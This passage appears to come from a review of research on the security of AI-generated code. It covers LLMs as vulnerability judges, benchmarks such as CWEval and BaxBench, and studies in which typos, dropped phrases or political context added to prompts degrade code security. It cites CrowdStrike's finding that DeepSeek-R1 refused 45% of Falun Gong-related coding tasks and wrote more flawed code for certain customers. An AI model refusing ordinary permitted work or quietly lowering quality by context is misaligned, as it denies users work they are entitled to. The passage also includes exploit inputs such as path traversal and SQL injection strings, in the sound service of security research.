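Language models can read code without a fixed list of rules, so researchers increasingly ask them whether a program is secure. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested this approach on 400 insecure and 400 secure programs from CyberNative, a public dataset.

| Judge | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
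|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 62% |
| CodeQL | 38% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 97% | 6% |

The three large models caught most weaknesses but raised so many false alarms that their accuracy was only 58% to 63%. CodeQL was no more accurate than chance. Some of the alarms counted as false may be correct, since a program labelled secure in the dataset could contain a different weakness.

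The best judge was a very small model that Xu and colleagues trained for this purpose. Its accuracy was 95.5% on the dataset but fell to 83.8% on 142 newly generated Python programs that people had labelled. CodeQL's accuracy on the same programs was only 43.0%. The small model's drop suggests that it had partly learned the style of its training data, and a reworded prompt can also change the style of the code.

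People do not always agree on which code is secure either. Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced engineers label 50 RiskyPy programs, and the engineers agreed on only 33. The model used as a judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. This makes the model about as reliable as a single engineer, and it means the precision figures for RiskyPy are approximate.

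Models do much better when they have evidence from a running program. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged whether inputs that crashed a program demonstrated a particular flaw, with 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall.

Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 of their own flawed programs to review, and the models recognised the flaw in 70. But every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The large models that Xu and colleagues tested as judges came fairly close to calling all code vulnerable.

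A judge's stated confidence would be useful if it were well calibrated, meaning that code rated 80% likely to be secure is secure 80% of the time. Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to rate their own solutions to 100 security-related Python tasks and compared the ratings with test results. On average, GPT-4o-mini rated its programs about 60% likely to be secure, but only about 14% were. Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next were also overconfident. The temperature setting made little difference.

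Part of this gap arises because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. Calibration improved when they left out the failing programs. They also report two sets of figures for how often a model gave at least 80% confidence to insecure code: 17.5% to 38.3%, depending on the model, in one analysis, and 9.0% to 16.9% in another. When the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in whole software projects, the figure was 70% to 83%, so a model's confidence is not a good reason for a developer to skip a review.

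### What analysers are good for

Static analysers remain useful despite these errors, mainly because they are fast and need little computation. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, Bandit and Semgrep processed all 1,355 files in 77 seconds, while searching the clean files with a language model and trying out exploits took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens. Analysers also don't need a hand-written security test for each task, and tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep cover several languages.

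Analysers such as Bandit are also repeatable, giving the same result for the same file if the version and rules are unchanged. More powerful methods are not always repeatable. Two identical runs of ESBMC disagreed on 537 programs because the computer's load affected how many analyses timed out.

Repeatability is valuable in a perturbation study, which compares versions of one program. An analyser with no rule for weak password hashing will miss that weakness under every wording, so the omission will not create a false difference. For a weakness it covers, a new warning identifies the rule and line, so a person can check whether the rewording caused a flaw. Reviewing only the programs whose verdict changed takes far less work than reviewing all of them, but it will not uncover security changes that the analyser missed.

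### When broken code looks secure

Comparing code generated from original and altered prompts works only if the analyser can parse both sets of programs. Suppose a model writes 100 programs from the original prompts, and an analyser parses all of them and flags 40. The researchers then add typos to the prompts. Half of the 100 new programs contain syntax errors and produce no warnings, and the analyser flags 20 of the other 50. The measured vulnerability rate falls from 40% to 20%, so typos appear to make the code safer, but the rate among programs the analyser could parse is 40% both times.

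Perturbed prompts can produce code that a static analyser cannot parse, as they did when Romanou and colleagues split words. The analyser may find nothing to flag in such code, and a program that parses but omits the risky feature will also look clean. In experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, a version of FDSP that used Semgrep cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's RiskyPy programs with a Semgrep warning from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the resulting programs had no warnings and did not work.

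Code that an analyser cannot parse can also distort comparisons between human and AI programmers. ESBMC at first failed to parse 90% of the human programs in *The Illusion of Safety* but only 23% of those generated by Gemma, mainly because of one line that many human programmers include at the top of a file. Counting unparsed programs as safe would have made the human code appear much safer than Gemma's.

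A perturbation study that uses an analyser should therefore also run functional tests and report how many programs failed to parse. It can then report the secure share of working code, which is the number of programs that work and pass the security check divided by the number that work. However, a perturbation may break the programs for difficult tasks first, so the shares before and after it may cover different mixes of tasks. Comparing only tasks on which the model's code works under both wordings avoids this problem but reduces the sample size.

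## How do vulnerability benchmarks decide that code is secure?

Vulnerability benchmarks consist of programming tasks that are likely to produce particular weaknesses. The early benchmarks scored security alone, usually with a static analyser. Most of the recent ones give credit only to programs that are secure and also work, and this change has altered which models and methods score well.

### Scoring security alone

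In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs based on high-risk weaknesses and had GitHub Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers checked for weaknesses with CodeQL and by hand, but did not test whether the programs worked as intended.

Several benchmarks followed. SecurityEval (2022) is hand-made and covers more types of weakness. LLMSecEval (2023) turned the Copilot programs into plain-English requests, and CodeLMSec (2024) automated the search for prompts that lead a model to write vulnerable code. CyberSecEval (2023), from Meta, is much larger because it draws its samples automatically from open-source projects. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, criticise SecurityEval and CyberSecEval for describing tasks so vaguely that even a person may not know what the program should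 do, which makes it impossible to write good functional tests for them.

Without functional tests, a program that does nothing scores as secure, because security checks only detect dangerous patterns in the code or bad results when the code runs. For example, a lookup function that always returns an empty list would get a perfect security score.

Published scores show signs of this problem. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) reused 54 of the Copilot scenarios, added 270 more complex ones, and had a language model judge whether the completed programs contained the target weakness. Of the 20 models tested, Qwen1.5-7B-chat had the highest share of secure programs, at 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o. But it solved only 27.8% of HumanEval problems, while GPT-4o solved 90.2%. Some of the smaller model's programs may have been secure because they did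 so little, but this is a guess, since Mou and colleagues did not run functional tests on the scenarios.

Researchers first tried to solve this problem by using a separate benchmark, such as HumanEval, to test whether a model's code works. But HumanEval tasks are mostly small algorithms, with no databases, files or passwords. A model can therefore learn to avoid security-sensitive operations and still do well on both HumanEval and the vulnerability benchmark.

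SafeCoder, a method that trains models on secure code, may be an example. When its developers tested security and function on separate benchmarks, the training made CodeLlama-7B's code much safer, and the code worked as well as before. Peng and colleagues then tested the same model on tasks that check whether each program is both working and secure. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the secure share rose only from 45% to 48%, so in this test SafeCoder mainly made the model write fewer working programs.

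### Scoring both together

The secure-and-functional rate counts a program only if it passes both checks. Its formula is that of pass@k with a stricter condition:

secure-and-functional rate at k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)],

where n is the number of programs generated for a task and s is the number that both work and are secure. Peng and colleagues call this func-sec@k. Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, call the same quantity SecurePass@k.

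Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task. Of these, 80 work, and 40 of the 80 are also secure, so the secure share of working code is 50%. The chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the 100 both works and is secure is 40% for k = 1 and about 93% for k = 5. In both cases, a developer who keeps a working program at random has a 50% chance of getting a secure one.

Both numbers are needed. A second model might write 50 working programs, 40 of them secure. Its rate is also 40%, but its secure share is 80%, so a developer who discards broken code is much safer with it. A third model might write only two working programs, both secure. Its secure share is 100%, but hardly anyone would want to use it because so little of its code works.

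Scoring security and functionality jointly can reverse a judgment about a method. Shi and Zhang compared several ways of making models write safer code, including INDICT, in which model agents criticise the code with the help of security tools. INDICT produced a higher share of secure programs than Shi and Zhang's own method, but it had the lowest functional pass rate of all the methods and a lower joint score than theirs. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found the same pattern after running 29 security techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The baseline drew about four programs and kept one that passed the public tests and had few analyser warnings. Compared with this baseline, 23 of the techniques reduced the number of programs that CyberSecEval's detector flagged, but only 6 raised the secure-and-functional rate on Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

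Early benchmarks that test both functionality and security differ mainly in how they check security. CodeGuard+ contains 94 scenarios, many of them from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* and SecurityEval, and adds unit tests to the CodeQL checks. The unit tests catch empty programs, but the security results are still subject to CodeQL's errors. CodeSecEval, with 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability, and SeCodePLT, with 1,345 short Python tasks, check security by running the code instead.

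### One task in CWEval

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task comes with a description, a functional oracle, a security oracle, and at least two working reference solutions written by the researchers, including one that is secure and one that fails the security oracle.

The descriptions follow three rules. The task must involve an operation where security matters, such as opening a file whose name comes from a user. The description must not hint at security, so words such as "safe" may not appear, even in variable names. The function must be simple and clearly specified, so that a failure reflects how the model handles security rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

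One task concerns redirects. Many websites send visitors on to an address contained in a link, for instance after they log in. If the site accepts any address, an attacker can send out a link that starts at the trusted site and ends at a fake login page. Suppose the description asks for a function that returns the address if it belongs to a given domain or one of its subdomains, and otherwise returns an empty string. The two reference solutions might then look like this (a simplified illustration, not the benchmark's own code):

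```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse

# Works but is insecure
def redirect_target(url, domain):
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    return url if host.endswith(domain) else ""

# Works and is secure
def redirect_target(url, domain):
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    allowed = host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)
    return url if allowed else ""
```

The scoring has two steps:

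1. The functional oracle calls the function with the domain `example.com` and three ordinary addresses. Both versions return `https://example.com/home` and `https://shop.example.com`, and both reject `https://other.org`.
2. The security oracle tries `https://evilexample.com`, which anyone could register. The name ends in "example.com", so the insecure version returns it and fails. The secure version requires a dot before the domain and returns an empty string.

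A model's solution counts only if it passes both steps. It need not resemble either reference solution, because the oracles check only what the function returns. CodeQL's rule for this weakness instead analyzes the code itself, and Peng and colleagues show that it misses insecure variants and flags a secure one.

Other tasks need different evidence. For programs that an attacker could stall with a carefully chosen input, the oracle sets a time limit. For SQL injection, it checks whether the data is still intact, and for memory errors in C, it compiles the program with a sanitizer.

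The reference solutions test the benchmark itself. The insecure solution shows that a working program can have the flaw, and the secure one shows that a program can avoid it without losing any functionality. If the secure solution failed a functional test, the task would unfairly penalize models that write secure code.

Models with similar functional scores can differ in security on these tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote slightly more working programs than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (70.7% against 69.0%), but fewer that were also secure (35.3% against 38.1%).

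### Attacking whole applications

CWEval's tasks are single functions, but many weaknesses appear only when several parts of a program interact. BaxBench has 392 tasks across six programming languages, and each task requires a complete web back end, the part of an application that runs on the server. Security experts wrote the benchmark's exploits, which are scripts that attack the finished application.

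To run such a test on an application built around the lookup function, a script could start the server with a small database and request Alice's record to check that the application works. It would then send `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name. If the reply contains other people's records, the exploit has succeeded. The script communicates with the application only over the network, so the same attack works whether the code is in Python or Rust.

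A successful exploit is very strong evidence that an application is insecure, because the harm has occurred. A failed exploit is weaker evidence that it is secure, since the application may still be open to a variant that nobody tried. Exploit-based scores are therefore more likely to overstate security than to understate it. Even so, in the original BaxBench experiments, exploits succeeded against around half of the working programs from each model.

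### Agents in existing projects

Coding agents mostly work on software that already exists. SusVibes contains 186 Python tasks derived from real commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a vulnerability. The agent implements a feature in the project, and functional and security tests then check the result. SecureVibeBench instead reconstructs the situations in which developers first introduced a vulnerability. According to Kadam's review, even the best agent on SecureVibeBench produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

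The "vibe" in both names refers to vibe coding, in which the user describes what the software should do and leaves the implementation to the agent. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, a harder test of vibe coding. It has 150 scenarios, 115 from the public record of known vulnerabilities and 35 that experts based on flaws in their companies' Java code. Each scenario yields three tasks of different sizes. In one scenario, the original program let attackers insert their own commands into a system call. Depending on the task, the agent must write the method that builds the call, the file that contains it, or the whole package. The specification describes what the call must achieve but doesn't mention security.

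Some existing security tests for the vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues studied inspected the source text, so a program could pass them by containing the right comments. The study's experts replaced these tests with attacks on the running program. They then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and rejected any test that this version passed.

Six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, so at most about a third of its working solutions were secure. Larger tasks lowered the functional pass rate but not the security rate, and agents that took more steps did not write safer code.

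The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on a policy the specification leaves out. Users of vibe coding seldom state such policies and rarely read the code, so the omission is part of the situation that Wu and colleagues wanted to measure, even if one can object that an agent should not lose points for failing to guess an unstated policy.

### How current models score

Kadam tested thirteen models on three of these benchmarks in October 2026, and the table shows results for six of the models. The CWEval and BaxBench columns give the secure-and-functional rate for one attempt per task. The last column gives the secure-and-functional rate on SusVibes divided by the functional pass rate.

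| Model | CWEval | BaxBench | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: works and is secure | SusVibes: secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 58.5% | 94.6% | 56.5% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.8% | 57.4% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.7% | 56.2% | 91.3% | 47.7% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.4% | 49.1% | 84.4% | 42.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 62.2% | 44.7% | 80.1% | 37.4% | 47% |
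| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 17% |

The order of the top three models on CWEval means little. Kadam ran every model three times, and Opus 5.5 scored 71.0%, 73.9% and 79.6%. CWEval has only 119 tasks, so a different verdict on four of them moves the score by 3.4 points. This variation is far too small to explain the differences between the top and bottom of the table.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. Opus 5.5 reached 56.5% on SusVibes and Fable 5 reached 25.1% on LSCBench, but for LSCBench Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured public vulnerabilities whose fixes were long and spread over several files. Scores can also have different denominators. *PRECEPT* (2026), which describes a way of giving coding agents security principles that evolve with experience, reports that 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure on new kinds of task, whereas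 Fable 5's 25.1% is a share of all tasks, including those where its code did not work.

### Adding changed prompts

None of these scores involves rewording the request. Joint scoring is easy to combine with the worst-case method from ReCode: a task then counts only if the code works and is secure for every variant of the prompt. The worst-case secure-and-functional rate at k is

average over tasks of [1 − C(n − w, k) / C(n, k)],

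where n is now the number of rounds of generation, each covering all the variants, and w is the number of rounds in which the code for every variant passes both checks. On the lookup task with ten wordings, model A scores 100% and model B 0%. Model C also scores 0%, although half of its programs are good.

This rate should be reported with the functional results. Suppose a model writes one program per prompt for 100 tasks. With the original wording, 80 programs work and 40 of those are secure. Over five wordings, the code always works for 70 tasks, and for 30 it always works and is secure. The functional loss is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, while the joint loss is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The larger joint loss doesn't show that rewording harmed security more than function, because the ten tasks that dropped out of the joint score may be the same ten where the code stopped working, in which case no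 program became vulnerable. A study should therefore record why each task failed.

Sampling noise lowers this score even more than it lowers Robust Pass, because joint rates are lower. A model with a constant 40% chance of success on each variant passes all five only about 1% of the time. A fair comparison would also run the original prompt five times and apply the same all-or-nothing rule.

LSCBench has a similar score, which counts a scenario only if the agent succeeds at all three sizes. The best model did this in 12% of scenarios. If success at one size were independent of success at the others, the model's average success rate of 25.1% would give at most 1.6%, so it avoids some vulnerabilities fairly consistently. It avoids many others at one size but not at another. However, the three tasks ask for different amounts of code, so the score does not test the effect of rewording a prompt.

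### What a good score leaves open

Each of these benchmarks gives a task one fixed wording, so the score does not measure how much the security of a model's code depends on the phrasing of the request. Most tasks also target only one weakness. The redirect tests would miss a password written into the code, and they cover only the attacks somebody thought of. For example, the secure function above accepts `https://evil.com\@example.com`. Python's parser takes everything before the @ as a user name and reports the host as example.com, but browsers read the backslash as a slash and go to evil.com. BaxBench is broader, since a program must resist every exploit written for its task, but the list of exploits is still finite.

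Finally, a model may have been trained on the answers. CWEval has been public since early 2025, with its tests and secure reference solutions, and the training data of the top three models in the table ends between March and June 2026. OpenAI found this kind of memorisation when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of repair tasks. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. LSCBench is newer, but the fixes for most of its vulnerabilities were public before the models were trained. The agents' low scores suggest that this did not help them much.

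Memorised tasks would also distort a perturbation study. If a model reproduces a memorised secure solution when given the original prompt but not a paraphrase, the security of its code will seem to depend more on wording than it does for new requests.

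## Can a typo or a missing phrase make generated code vulnerable?

Small changes to a prompt can make a model write vulnerable code. Researchers have shown this by altering letters, leaving out phrases and adding irrelevant facts about the customer. It is much harder to say how often this would happen to an ordinary developer, because most of the changes did not affect security, and chance or the choice of tasks may explain some of the reported effects.

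### Seventeen prompts for one function

Seventeen of the 89 unfinished programs in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* are versions of the same program. GitHub Copilot has to complete each version by writing a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. The researchers collected up to 25 working suggestions per version and used CodeQL to check them for SQL injection. The table shows seven of these versions.

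| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions | Copilot's top suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | Safe |
| "delete" instead of "remove" | 9 of 25 | Vulnerable |
| Same request, clauses reworded | 10 of 25 | Vulnerable |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 | Safe |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | Safe |
| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 | Safe |
| A vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | Vulnerable |

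When the prompt contained misspellings, the share of generated code that was vulnerable rose from 24% to 57%. According to Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 4% of the time. But the experiment compares sixteen altered prompts with the same original, and the Bonferroni correction for sixteen tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.3%, so the increase is not statistically significant after correction.

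The original prompt may also have looked safer than it is by chance. Without the two versions that add a database function, the altered prompts produced 129 vulnerable programs out of 346, or 37%. If the true rate for the original prompt were also 37%, a sample of 25 would contain six or fewer vulnerable programs about one time in eight. Such a sample would make nearly every change to the prompt look harmful.

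Chance cannot explain the effect of the added functions. With a vulnerable example above the task, all but one suggestion were vulnerable, and with a safe example none were, although the request was the same. In this experiment, the quality of the surrounding code mattered far more than spelling. In a later talk, *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that Copilot mostly stayed near its baseline apart from these two cases. They added that one changed comment had still made the top suggestion vulnerable, which matters because developers see that suggestion first.

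### Altering every token

Sternfeld and colleagues ran a vastly larger experiment and checked the code with CWEval's functional and security tests instead of a static analyser. They used 108 prompts in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and changed each token of each prompt in 18 ways, six of each kind:

- One character became a different random letter.
- Three characters in the token became random letters.
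- A similar token replaced the whole token. The script picked it at random from the ten tokens whose numerical representations in the model were closest.

Each variant contained only one such change. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants. The three main models, CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, generated about 700,000 programs in total at temperature 0. As a check, Sternfeld and colleagues repeated the one-character and three-character changes with gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

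They compared the test verdicts for each variant with those for the original prompt. To separate lost security from lost function, they counted three kinds of flip:

| Original program | Program from the variant | Function flips | Secure-and-functional verdict flips | Security-only flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | Works, insecure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works, secure | Doesn't work | Yes | Yes | No |
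| Works, insecure | Works, secure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works, insecure | Doesn't work | Yes | No | No |

Security-only flips are the best evidence that a typo affected security. The script did not protect names or example values, and a similar token can have a different meaning, so some variants no longer described the same program. A function flip may therefore mean only that the model followed the altered request. But in a security-only flip between two working programs, the new code still passes the original functional tests, so the altered prompt evidently still conveyed the basic task.

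### How often the verdict changed

All three main models showed both function flips and security-only flips. Function flips were more common, as one would expect, because a security-only flip requires the program to keep working while it gains or loses a protection. Changing a single letter had about as much effect as replacing a token.

Sternfeld and colleagues call a task affected if at least ten of its variants, only about 0.5% of them, changed the verdict. When they raised the threshold to 50 variants, many tasks still had function flips, but fewer had security-only flips. If ten of a task's 2,000 variants are harmful, a developer who makes one random slip has a 0.5% chance of hitting one of them. That risk is small for one person, but a thousand such requests would produce about five flawed programs.

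Many Python tasks were affected, but only a small fraction of each task's variants changed the result. Few Go tasks were affected, but those were very sensitive.

Prompt changes did more harm than good, especially with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, but the rates of harm and improvement have different denominators. Harm is measured among variants of prompts whose original program passed, as the share that spoiled the program. Improvement is measured among variants of prompts whose original program failed, as the share that repaired it. If a model passes both tests on 40% of tasks, and changes spoil 10% of these results and repair 5% of the others, the spoiled results lower the secure-and-functional rate by 4 percentage points and the repaired ones raise it by 3, for a net drop of only 1 point. A model can therefore be quite unpredictable on individual tasks while its benchmark score hardly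 changes.

The damage also depended on the position of the change. On average, it increased over the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle and decreased towards the end. At most positions where a change could affect security, only a few of the 18 variants did so, so the effect often depended on the exact letters. At a few positions, nearly every variant changed the result, and these tended to be in essential parts of the request, such as the values in its worked examples.

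These results could be due to greedy decoding (temperature 0), where a tiny shift in probability can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, generating ten programs from each original and altered prompt. They compared the pass counts with Fisher's exact test and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results accepted as significant. With ten programs per prompt, the test can detect only large effects. If all ten original programs pass, at least five of the ten new ones must fail for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, even before the correction. Significant changes still appeared in every combination of model and language, so greedy decoding is not the sole cause.

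The main limitation is the choice of models. Sternfeld and colleagues lacked the resources to run so many prompts on the largest models, and none of the five they tested is close to the best now available. The random letters they used as typos also differ from real typing errors, which often involve neighbouring keys.

### How one character removed a guard

The clearest example is the archive task described earlier, in which DeepSeek-Coder left out its guard after one comma became a V. The comma stood about a quarter of the way into the prompt, in a sentence asking the Python function to return True if it succeeds and False otherwise. The essential difference between the two programs, in simplified form, is this:

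```python
# Original prompt
for item in archive.getmembers():
    target = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(folder, item.name))
    if os.path.commonprefix([folder, target]) != folder:
        raise Exception("File would land outside the folder")
archive.extractall(folder)

# Prompt with "otherwiseV"
archive.extractall(folder)
```

Suppose the folder is `/srv/uploads` and an attacker sends an archive containing a file named `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means "go up one folder".

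1. The first program joins the two paths and resolves them to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the user accounts on a Linux system.
2. This path does not begin with `/srv/uploads`, so the program stops before it unpacks anything and returns False.
3. The second program unpacks the archive without looking at the names. If it has permission, it overwrites the list of accounts.

Both programs unpack a harmless archive correctly, so a functional test cannot distinguish them. The typo removed no information, because the prompt later repeats that the function should return True on success and False otherwise. Neither the sentence with the typo nor the later one mentions where the files may go.

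The guarded program is not entirely safe either. `commonprefix` compares paths character by character, so the guard would accept a file that lands in `/srv/uploads-old`, which also begins with `/srv/uploads`. The program counts as secure because it passed the benchmark's test, but the flip to the unguarded version still removes real protection.

In another case, Qwen3-Coder was asked to write a C++ function that lists the contents of a folder chosen by the user. With the original prompt, the generated code passed the folder name to the `ls` command as a separate argument. When "LotY" replaced "path" in the description, the code instead inserted the name into a command string that the shell ran, so a user who enters `tmp && echo hacked!` can run a second command. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the change removed the cue that the folder name is untrusted. This is doubtful, because the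 altered sentence and a later line both still describe the folder as "user-provided".

### When a change made the code safer

Some changes had the opposite effect. One Python task asks for a function that adds a user ID to the address of a web service and returns nothing if the ID is empty or invalid. Qwen3-Coder's original program did not check which characters the ID contained, so an attacker could supply an ID that changed the address and made the server send a request it should not.

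When Sternfeld and colleagues altered either mention of "user ID" in the description, or either copy of the example value `aBc123`, the model usually added a check that the ID contains only letters and digits. At least 70% of the variants at these positions changed whether the code was judged both secure and functional. In a C task about subdomains, altering the example values did harm, because it led the same model to drop a character check.

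Sternfeld and colleagues suggest an explanation for the improvement. When an essential part of the prompt is damaged, the model may rely more on patterns from its training data, which happen to include the check. They did not test this. Whatever the cause, a model less sensitive to prompt changes would have kept writing the insecure function.

### Leaving out a phrase

Developers also shorten their requests. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when part of a sentence is missing. They used a parser to divide each sentence in LLMSecEval's 150 plain-English prompts into grammatical constituents, such as noun phrases and subordinate clauses. A script then removed one constituent at a time to create variants.

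This gave 4,320 variants for each of three programming languages, or 12,960 in total. Three open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B) each answered every variant, producing 38,880 programs. Cicalese and colleagues report 40,230 because they also count 1,350 programs generated from the original prompts. They scanned the programs with CodeQL's standard queries and counted a program as vulnerable if it had at least one finding.

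The table gives the vulnerability rate for the original prompts and then the rate after part of the prompt is removed. The denominator is the number of programs that CodeQL could analyse.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 32B | Phi-4 | Athene-V2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40.7% → 45.5% | 38.0% → 45.2% | 37.3% → 39.1% |
| Java | 10.1% → 10.1% | 9.2% → 8.4% | 5.5% → 9.7% |
| C | 1.4% → 0.3% | 0.7% → 0.5% | 1.4% → 0.5% |

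All three models produced more vulnerable Python programs when phrases were removed from the prompts. Cicalese and colleagues write the opposite in their text, but the counts in their results show an increase. The increase is small, equivalent to about 3 extra vulnerable programs for Athene, 7 for Qwen and 11 for Phi-4 across 150 original prompts.

Part of the increase may come from long prompts, which have more constituents and so produce more variants, while each original prompt counts only once. If long prompts tend to describe riskier programs, the vulnerability rate will be higher among the variants even if removing a phrase has no effect.

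The same problem affects the most striking result. Cicalese and colleagues report that Python code became steadily riskier the later in the prompt they removed a constituent. When they removed one from the sixth sentence, 100% of Qwen's and Phi-4's programs were vulnerable. They conclude that the ends of prompts contain important conditions. But only prompts with at least six sentences can lose something from the sixth, so these figures come from a few long prompts. Athene's 87.5% rate for the eighth sentence would fit seven vulnerable programs out of eight. These long prompts might lead to vulnerable code even with nothing removed. Comparing each variant's program with the one generated from its original prompt would test this.

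Cicalese and colleagues report risk ratios, which divide the vulnerability rate for one kind of removal by the rate for all other removals. The highest ratio in the Java results is 2.31, for Phi-4 when something was removed from the first sentence. Of those programs, 8.6% were vulnerable, compared with 9.2% for the untouched prompts. The ratio is high because removals elsewhere had even lower rates, so it isn't evidence that shortening the first sentence made the code less safe.

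Among types of constituent, question and relative words such as "how" stood out. When they were removed from prompts, 70% to 85% of the Python programs were vulnerable, depending on the model. These percentages match 19, 21 and 23 programs out of 27, so this sample is also small and may come from only a few prompts. Cicalese and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 109 original and 353 shortened prompts, generating three programs for each, and saw the same trends. The repeat makes sampling noise a less likely explanation but does not remove the effect of long prompts.

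The low rates for C are probably due more to how the code was checked than to the code itself. LLMSecEval grew out of the Copilot scenarios of Pearce and colleagues, who found weaknesses in 258 of 513 C programs in the main part of their study. They looked for one specific weakness per task, partly by hand, whereas Cicalese and colleagues relied on CodeQL's general queries and warn that its coverage differs between languages. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 50% to below 1%.

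Nor did the study include functional tests, so its rates may count useless programs as safe.

### A missing phrase can be a missing requirement

Removing a phrase from a prompt can change what the developer has asked for, so it is not purely a test of wording. For example, "look up a user by name only if the visitor is logged in" becomes, without the login condition, a request for a function that shows the record to anybody. A model that writes this function has followed its instructions, and the code is insecure because the request no longer contains that condition.

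Cicalese and colleagues describe some of the constituents this way, including conditions that begin with "only if", qualifiers such as "authorized", and verbs such as "validate". Removing other constituents is harmless or only makes the sentence ungrammatical. The study's rates combine all of these removals, so they do not measure security robustness.

The results are still relevant to developers, who may drop a condition without noticing when they shorten a prompt. If a typo causes the model to leave out a guard, the remedy is to make the model more robust to typos. That will not help if the guard is missing because the prompt lacks a condition, in which case somebody has to state the condition or the model has to supply it unasked.

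### Irrelevant facts about the customer

A third kind of change leaves the coding task untouched and adds information that should not matter. The best-known example is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, CrowdStrike told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan".

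With 121 combinations of phrases and five runs per prompt, each tested model produced 30,250 answers. Another language model rated their security from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the answers to check its ratings, and the language model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports significant increases for several other phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. When the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, the model refused to write any code in 45% of cases.

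The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination has 250 answers, so the increase is from about 48 vulnerable answers to 68. A gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and CrowdStrike could choose its example from 120 combinations. The phrase also added both an industrial control system and Tibet to the prompt. According to *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier Tom's Hardware account of CrowdStrike's tests, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system contained flaws when the prompt named no group or region. If that figure comes from the same experiment, nearly half of the increase is due to the control system, and the part due to Tibet could easily have arisen by chance.

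In the same account, the share of flawed code for a control system rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. With 250 answers in each condition, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The result also suggests that the effect is not limited to topics that are sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given certain names negative associations that carry over into programming. Some of the code also had problems beyond security. In one answer for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into a program that was not valid PHP. CrowdStrike ran no systematic functional tests, so we can't tell from its rates whether the code became less secure in particular or worse in general.

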